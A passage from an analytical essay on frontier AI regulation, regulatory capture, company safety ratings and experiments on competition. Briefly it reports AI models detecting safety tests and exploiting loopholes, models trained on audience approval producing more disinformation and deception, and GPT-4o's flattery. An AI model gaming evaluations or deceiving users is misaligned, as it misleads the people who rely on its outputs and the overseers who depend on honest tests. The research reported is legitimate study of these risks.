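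David Sacks had barriers to entry in mind when he warned of regulatory capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies an old theory about "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI regulation. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported the ban because it brought them customers. In the institute's version, people worried about AI safety are the Baptists and the established companies are the bootleggers. Frazier (2026) adds in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* that vague rules can make developers stick to familiar methods even when new ones would be safer.

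Both explanations can be true of the same company. A barrier to entry might reduce the risk of catastrophe, since the race modeled by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is safer with fewer firms. They list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances. Frazier concedes that having many labs at the frontier may make loss of control or theft of a model more likely, but considers stagnation and capture certain if only a few companies remain. Someone who shares the critics' suspicions about motives could therefore still want the rule.

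In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as an outcome in which industry influence has turned policy against the public interest. The 17 experts they interviewed worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation with the wrong priorities. By this definition, talking lawmakers out of a useful rule is capture just as much as talking them into a harmful one.

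### What a company should support

A company that wants a common floor should want the rule to cover every rival that could match its models, including foreign and open-weight developers. It should accept some real burden itself, but it has no reason to place one on a start-up far from the frontier.

A company that wants regulation to act as a barrier to entry should prefer low thresholds, expensive procedures and licences that officials can refuse, and should dislike exemptions for small developers.

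A company that wants a common safety floor and one that wants to keep out competitors would both support a law that requires what they already do, because they could comply with little extra effort and the law would also bind their rivals. Some of the most publicised endorsements are therefore weak evidence of motive.

### The $500 million line

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law SB 315 all reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the RAISE amendment published by the New York State Senate, the act covers a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which would take 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about four months. The developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

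A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts about its model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A large one must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments, register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The attorney general can seek the act's civil penalties only from large developers.

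| State law | Extra duties above $500 million | Costs the law imposes | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and risk summaries | Fines up to $1 million | Anthropic backed it. OpenAI wanted federal or European compliance to count instead |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, plus registration | Share of the regulator's costs; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Anthropic backed it |
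| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus an annual independent audit | Audit fees and a charge to fund the regulator | Anthropic and OpenAI backed it. Three technology trade groups opposed it |

These thresholds are hard to reconcile with a plan to crush start-ups. A company that builds a chatbot on Claude, or spends a modest amount adapting Kimi, doesn't meet New York's computing test. The act also doesn't prevent anyone from publishing a model's weights, though it requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased ones.

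A hypothetical compliance bill of $10 million would take 2% of the revenue of a company just above the line, more than 160 times the share it would take of Anthropic's revenue. If these laws create a barrier, it probably affects companies of this size, which are more likely than tiny start-ups to become serious competitors.

The cost of funding the regulator should be a smaller problem. New York's act doesn't set how much companies must contribute, but if the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split that evenly, each would pay $2 million.

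### Lobbying that weakened a law

New York's original act was tougher. The amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million threshold, and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, which Anthropic earns about every six and a half minutes. The fine is therefore unlikely to worry the company much, though the bad publicity might.

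New York lawmakers also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. This looks more like the regulatory capture feared by the experts in Wei and colleagues' study than an attempt to keep out small companies.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in its AI law over the objections of NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which argued that there were no certified auditors or settled standards yet. Their worry is reasonable, but the first audits aren't due until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law the first in America to require audits of large AI developers.

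OpenAI had been less supportive of California's bill. In August 2025, it asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they followed a federal or European equivalent. Its later support for the Illinois legislation may reflect a change of view, but by then fewer of the requirements were new. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have together created a national compliance standard. A company already preparing for two of the laws faces little extra burden from the third, apart from the audit.

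None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety. Each developer writes its own framework, so a careless company can comply by promising little. In Illinois, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework. In New York, a large developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The laws still make it harder for a company to break its promises quietly, which helps rivals that keep theirs. But they don't reduce the competitive pressure on Anthropic much, since a rival can lawfully choose weaker safeguards. On this evidence, the laws Anthropic supported put a fairly small burden on it and didn't exclude its smallest rivals. That fits the common-floor explanation better than the barrier explanation, but it doesn't test either rigorously.

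### Proposals for licences

A licence can exclude competitors much more effectively than a disclosure rule can. In July 2026, Altman proposed an American-led international forum to certify countries, companies and safety standards. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the forum would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. Axios noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

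This proposal fits the barrier explanation better than the state laws do. A start-up without a certificate could lose its customers and the models its product is built on. The risk of those losses would also make the rule harder for a careless competitor to ignore. The effect on small companies would depend heavily on the design, since a forum that tested only the most capable models would threaten few of them.

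Anthropic also wants more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which need safety certification before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism.

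That would put some of Anthropic's revenue at risk, because officials could stop it from selling its best model. The threshold would also spare most small companies. But Amodei wants to require developers of advanced models to protect their weights, and doesn't explain how this would apply to a company that publishes them. Without an exception, the rule would outlaw the business model of some of Anthropic's cheapest rivals. Amodei may well think that publishing the weights of such advanced models is too dangerous, but Anthropic would still benefit commercially.

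Waiting for approval could cost a developer more than the test itself. A start-up with enough cash for a year would use up a quarter of it during a three-month wait. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release, because its capacity limits how strong a pre-release check can be. It also suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs.

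Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, prefers competing private verifiers because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, according to Capitol Releases. He wants the verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes. They would need this accountability because a verifier that depends on developers for its fees may win business by being lenient, and competition would then lower standards among verifiers instead of labs.

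### Licensing without a law

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the United States may already have a licensing system, even though Congress hasn't created one. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic's best models offline, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

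So far, this informal system has burdened the leading AI companies. They hadn't asked for it, so it is hard to argue that they arranged it to keep out rivals.

The system also works poorly as a common floor, because no order can switch off a published open-weight model. An open-weight developer in China could gain customers while American companies wait for permission. If officials decide case by case, a company with good connections in Washington may get a quicker answer than a safer company without them.

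### The federal bills

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July scaled developers' duties to their size and concentrated on a handful of companies. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

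Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier welcomed the big companies' calls for regulation and said all companies should have to accept independent monitors. Such a rule would require Anthropic's rivals to do something Anthropic had volunteered to do. If "all companies" included small ones, a monitor's salary could be a serious expense for them.

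The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would mostly restrain the leading companies and wouldn't give them an obvious advantage over smaller ones. A leading company that campaigned for it would give much better evidence of wanting a common floor than one that endorsed another disclosure law.

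Unlike earlier drafts, the three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed at uniform national rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. ArcaMax reported that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had objected to the same feature in the Great American AI Act, an earlier House draft with a $500 million threshold. Steinhauser argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces.

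A federal rule that overrides stricter state laws sets a ceiling as well as a floor, which makes a company's motives for supporting it harder to judge. A company could truthfully say that it favours regulation while supporting the rule to escape Illinois's audit.

### The lobbying bills

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, about three times as much. 정 takes these figures from the Financial Times, which concluded that both companies wanted to prevent excessive regulation and gain influence over the rules. The totals don't separate spending on the two aims, and they exclude state lobbying and campaign spending.

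OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also discussed an industry-funded body whose experts would evaluate high-risk models. It would be modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Musk supports slowing down but is wary of letting the big companies lead rule-making through such a body. He competes with all three and may have a commercial motive, but Karpf's worry about who would pay Anthropic's evaluators also applies here, because the industry would fund the body.

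Meta opposes a single set of rules for the whole industry, though it doesn't object to independent evaluation. Meta and Nvidia both gain commercially from lighter regulation, so their warnings about regulatory capture deserve the same scrutiny as the leading AI companies' requests for rules.

### When a weak standard lowers safety

Even a rule written with good intentions can backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a provider that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for medical screening. The provider raises safety from zero to *x*, and the specialist raises it further to *y*. In the simplest case, revenue equals *y*, the two split it evenly, and each pays the square of the safety it adds:

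provider's profit = *y*/2 − *x*²

specialist's profit = *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)²

Without regulation, each adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.40. The product is already at 0.50, but the rule lowers its safety to 0.40. The provider can now do no safety work at all, because it knows the specialist will have to reach 0.40 alone. The provider's profit rises to 0.20, while the specialist's falls to 0.04, which is still better than giving up.

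With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. Laufer and colleagues use 0.49 in their own example. They also prove that for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak standard backfires.

A rule for both companies can do much better. If the provider must reach 0.50 and the finished product must reach 1, each company adds 0.50 and earns 0.25. Safety doubles and both profits rise by a third. The companies couldn't rely on an informal agreement to achieve this, because if the provider added 0.50 voluntarily, the specialist would add only 0.25 and the provider would earn 0.125. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why companies openly ask for regulation.

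The two companies in this model are a supplier and its customer, so the result doesn't directly support Bueno de Mesquita's argument about rivals. It suggests that a provider might also want rules because they can stop its customers from relying on its safety work and neglecting their own.

### Why another model finds no backfiring

Tsoy finds that minimum standards never reduce safety investment, whether they apply to the provider or to the firms that use its model. The main reason is that those firms invest more when the provider invests less. Suppose a travel agency wants nine units of useful safety data in total. If the provider supplies five, the agency adds four, and if the provider supplies none, the agency adds all nine. The total is nine either way, so a legal minimum of seven would not change it.

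In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the unregulated specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider has done, so less work by the provider means a less safe product. The two models also differ in when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on how to split the revenue before doing any safety work, and the provider keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates its fee after its safety training, so it can charge more for a safer AI model. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues simplify costs and leave out both competition between the firms and a direct account of bargaining.

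Which model fits better probably depends on the risk. A travel agency can train its chatbot to stop giving legal advice, but it has neither the expertise nor much reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a provider's neglect of that risk would go uncorrected. This is an argument for regulating the provider directly, as the state laws do. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks like biological weapons.

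Strict standards have a different drawback in Tsoy's model, where they reduce profits and may lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Fines for accidents also raise safety but reduce profits. Subsidies can raise both safety and profits, though they cost public money. A moderate standard for the provider can increase the industry's combined profit, because the provider otherwise does too little of the safety work that helps every customer.

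That standard lowers the provider's profit, because the provider had already chosen the most profitable amount of safety work and must now do more. A real company might still accept the lower profit because the rule also restrains its competitors or drives some of them out of the market, but a model with a single provider can't separate these two motives.

### Liability instead of standards

Governments could also make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of setting a standard. This avoids most of the fixed cost that worries critics of regulation, since a small company wouldn't have to buy an audit or wait for a licence. But liability gives developers too little reason to prevent a disaster that they couldn't pay for or that victims couldn't trace to them. Frazier worries that vague liability would discourage developers from trying safer methods. The Institute for Security and Technology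 treats liability for severe harm as a backstop to testing and wouldn't give companies a blanket exemption for following the rules. It says the hardest part is turning this principle into a workable standard. The SAFE AI Act would combine the two approaches by making developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. New York's RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights.

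## What comparisons between AI companies show

How much AI companies need rules or liability depends on what they already do for safety. Several groups now grade them on this, mostly from what the companies publish. The grades vary widely and many have fallen recently, but it's much harder to tell whether competition is the reason.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest set of grades is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute gathers evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, who co-wrote the race model by Emery and colleagues, use this evidence to assign grades from A to F in the domains they know. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The institute averages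 the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2, and a company with an overall average below 0.7 fails.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade | Grade, December 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
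| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | F |

Four of the eight companies with an earlier grade did worse this time, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Some of these changes may be small, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute also added indicators for serious incidents and military use, so companies could lose marks for things that hadn't counted before.

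Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all improved their grades since the first edition in 2024, while xAI has fallen to an F. In that edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.AI got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. If competition was lowering the grades of the four that improved, other factors more than offset it.

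Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is the weakest domain. Fortune (2025) reported that all the companies got Ds and Fs in this domain in the December edition too.

The institute campaigns on AI risk, and this affects what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. But these are only two of 37 indicators, and they can't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

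The evidence also stops at June 3, so these grades take no account of the attack on Hugging Face or OpenAI's later pauses.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

To grade safety frameworks, the institute's experts use indicators developed by SaferAI, a non-profit that also publishes its own ratings. SaferAI's 2025 ratings were harsher. It gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than "weak". An earlier assessment by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had given Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%, while Google DeepMind was still preparing its framework. The two assessments applied different criteria to different documents, so the drop from 75% to 20% is almost no evidence that Google DeepMind became less careful.

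According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Yet Anthropic kept its C+ from the institute, and Meta's grade rose. The reviewers credited Meta with describing risks in more detail, so a company can apparently promise less and still keep its grade if it publishes a more detailed document.

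Companies' own accounts are also inconclusive. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own, but the reviewers gave OpenAI the higher grade.

### The transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, mainly measures openness. About a quarter of its 100 indicators concern risks, safeguards, monitoring and accountability, and the rest cover topics such as training data, computing power and customers. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information.

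For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on six others, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or dispute their scores.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
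|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies' reports, public documents on six others |

The scores were low from the start. The best companies in 2023 got between 47 and 54, which Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* said weren't "worth crowing about". (HAI is the university's institute for human-centred AI.)

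The index changed in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and then steep fall in average scores don't by themselves show how much companies' openness changed. In 2024, companies could earn points by revealing new facts in their reports. In 2025, the researchers made the questions harder, kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell:

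- Mistral, by 37 points
- Meta, by 29
- OpenAI, by 14
- Google, by 6
- Anthropic, by 5
- Amazon, by 2.

Mistral and Meta account for 66 of the 93 points lost. Mistral and Anthropic submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may have lowered their scores. Companies gained nearly ten points on average just by discussing their first scores with the researchers, so Anthropic's five-point drop could easily be noise.

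Meta's fall is harder to dismiss because it submitted a report both times. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Meta's 2025 score was for Llama 4, which has open weights. So Meta had become much less open about how it built and tested its models before it began withholding the weights of its best ones.

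### Staff, computing power and money

Inputs such as staff and computing power would show safety effort more directly, but companies publish very little about them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies in a survey how many of their researchers and engineers work mainly on technical safety. Five companies responded, and only Z.AI gave a number. It reported at least ten, in a team that handles immediate product safety, such as filters and protection against users who try to bypass them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their safety teams but didn't give their size.

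Wikis and blogs publish percentages for each lab's safety staff or budget, often without a traceable source. Figures without one are useless for comparing companies.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

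Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the promise covered only what it had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total had since grown tenfold, the promised amount would have made up 2% of it.

The 20% reported for OpenAI's new monitoring is a different quantity, and doesn't include research into controlling future models.

The largest sum in the survey responses comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes safety research and independent testing. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. That would be about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, but some of it will go to health, and the figure does not measure what the company itself spends on making its models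 safer.

The institute takes its list of safety publications from AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks companies' research, and adds newer papers. The institute's experts judge this research as part of the existential safety grade, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do better partly because they have published more useful work. A simple count of papers would be misleading because a company could split one result into five papers, or keep its most effective safeguard secret so that attackers can't study it.

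### Why similar companies score differently

Anthropic and xAI, American companies founded in 2021 and 2023, compete for many of the same engineers, chips and customers, but Anthropic's score on the safety index is four times xAI's. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes from similar gaps in transparency scores that openness depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and much less on industry-wide incentives.

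Founders' stated beliefs don't consistently explain how their companies differ on safety. Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Mistral ranked last on safety. But xAI received a failing grade even though Musk publicly agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down. The institute also found that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said about safety didn't match how their companies behaved. The beliefs leaders act on may explain more, but we would have to infer those beliefs from the same conduct they are supposed to explain.

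The type of customer a company serves may partly explain how open it is. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, and they had the three highest transparency scores. But they aren't competing to build the most powerful model, so they may also have fewer secrets that a rival would want. Mistral sells to businesses too, but it didn't get a good safety grade.

Corporate form may also help explain the grades, since Anthropic and OpenAI, which ranked first and second, are both public benefit corporations. But the safety index gives companies credit for this kind of structure, which accounts for part of the connection. The structure may also matter less than the people running it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, points out that nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. Google and Meta are more than half a grade apart, although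 both are ordinary corporations that make most of their money from advertising.

The three companies at the top of the safety index also have some of the strongest models and the most money. In the race model by Emery and colleagues, companies that have fallen behind tend to cut corners to catch up, which fits the low grades of xAI and Mistral. But leading companies can also afford larger safety teams, and their models are more likely to be dangerous enough to need them. Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations reliably.

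### Why the scores can't show what competition does

Competition could lower safety at every AI company even though the companies differ widely from one another. Suppose it takes one point off each company's safety score. Without competition, Anthropic's score would rise from 2.66 to 3.66 and xAI's from 0.65 to 1.65. The gap between them would be 2.01 either way, so comparing the two companies can't reveal the effect. Detecting it would require a frontier company with no rivals, which doesn't exist.

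Competitive pressure that all the companies share might show up in the safety work that few or none of them do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, which would measure how much better people do at a dangerous task, such as planning an attack, with the model's help. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of their safety evaluations. Both take time and can produce embarrassing results, so a company with competitors has reason to skip them. But no law required either at the time, and a company without competitors might have skipped them too.

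Following the same companies over time doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because too much else changed. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of rivals grew, models became far more capable, and California and the European Union began to regulate AI. New laws may have pushed companies to publish fuller frameworks while competition pushed them to promise less. Regulation also differs between countries, and the reviewers thought that the grades of some Chinese companies reflected China's rules more than the companies' own initiative.

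More capable models need stronger precautions. In its December report, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a widening gap between what AI could do and how well companies were managing the risks. That gap can widen if capabilities grow faster than safety efforts, even when every company is spending more on safety.

Finally, an index based on public documents measures what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Suppose one company takes 20 precautions and publishes eight of them, while another takes 12 and publishes them all. The index would rank the second company higher. Competition could make this worse by giving companies more reason to hide their methods from rivals, which would lower their scores even if none had become less careful. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports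 are truthful.

Tests of AI models provide better evidence about the products than policy documents do. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. These results still don't isolate the effect of competition, because many open-weight models come from companies that are behind the leaders and have less money.

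A more convincing study would need a change in competition that affected some companies but not others, and several years of figures on safety staff and computing power, which the companies could already supply.

### What experts think

Experts have had to judge the effect of voluntary measures without such data. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They note that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few governments have begun to make some practices legally required. The count shows that frameworks have spread, but not whether any of the companies delayed or changed a model because of one.

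They also warn that pre-release safety tests have become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore run more tests than it did two years ago and get a better grade for it, but know less about its model.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated risks in their own fields, read one another's anonymous reasons and could then change their ratings. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race for an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems.

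The experts gave this risk an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. They put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as before, and at about 7% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

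The cut is nearly 60% for racing and about 44% for dangerous capabilities, so the experts may think racing is easier to fix. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the precautions, so one expert may have pictured better audits while another pictured a treaty with China.

The definition of a catastrophe was also broad. It included more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion, which Hurricane Katrina exceeded in 2005. People who specialise in competitive dynamics may be more worried about them than other experts are. When Saeri and colleagues asked the whole panel for their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most common answers.

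Saeri and colleagues conclude that voluntary action by developers won't be enough, because the benefits of slowing down are largely externalities. Many of the experts' written comments support this view and name race pressure and first-mover advantages as causes of the most severe risks. But the survey collected informed opinions about how companies behave under pressure, not observations of their decisions.

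## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

Company ratings can't isolate the effect of competition, but researchers can get closer by running artificial contests between people or AI models, or by studying industries where some firms faced more competition than others. Their results conflict, and differences between the cases explain much of the conflict.

### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play companies developing a technology. Participants played in pairs, and each chose safe or unsafe development in every round. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points.

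A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who had chosen unsafe development in every round, and it fell in proportion to the share of unsafe rounds. Even when the maximum was 90%, there was a strong temptation to choose unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe split the prize and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing everything, and expects about 99 points.

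Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made after the first round. The odds of an unsafe choice almost doubled if the opponent had just made one. If both players had just made safe choices, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

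The title emphasizes falling behind more than the data justify. The effect of a lead was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Players' response to their opponent's last move is a more robust finding, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that it is an association and may not be causal.

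The experiment can't show whether competition made people act less safely, because every pair competed under the same rules and no comparison group developed the same technology without a rival. Unsafe choices also endangered only the player who made them. The experiment is more useful as evidence about imitation, since it fits the worry that one careless company can lower everyone's standards.

### AI models trained to win an audience

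In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

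The trained models usually beat their untrained selves, even if only narrowly. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the texts for falsehoods and other problems. These are the results of the second method:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
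| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou report that disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6%, which is correct but sounds worse than a rise from under 2% to under 5%. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

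In most cases, success and dishonesty increased together, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. With the simpler method, Qwen's sales pitches became hardly any more persuasive, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half. The sales training also worked on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

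El and Zou tested training on an audience's approval, which also contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. They call the result a race to the bottom, but they did not vary the number of competitors. A monopolist that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way and get the same falsehoods. Competition makes the problem worse if it leads companies to rely more on such training.

### How flawed rivals can serve a user well

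*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result with a mathematical model. One example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also to sell its own drug.

Suppose drug A would do a patient 5 units of good and drug B would do 6. The maker of A gains 2 if the doctor prescribes A and loses 2 if the doctor prescribes B, so it values A at 7 and B at 4, and its AI model recommends A. The maker of B has the reverse gain and loss, so it values A at 3 and B at 8. Neither company shares the patient's interests, but the average of their values is 5 for A and 6 for B, the same as the good each drug would do the patient.

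Suppose the doctor can now try both models and pick one. If the doctor is getting worse advice than the models could give, at least one company must also be doing worse than it would under honest advice, because the companies' interests average out to the patient's. In this example, that company is the maker of B, which can win the doctor's business and sell more of its drug by offering honest advice.

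More generally, let *u* be the user's valuation of an outcome and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the valuations of *k* providers. The condition is that some set of non-negative weights *w* and a constant *c* make

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world, where ε is a small error. Collina and colleagues prove that a user who picks one provider after a trial then does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model.

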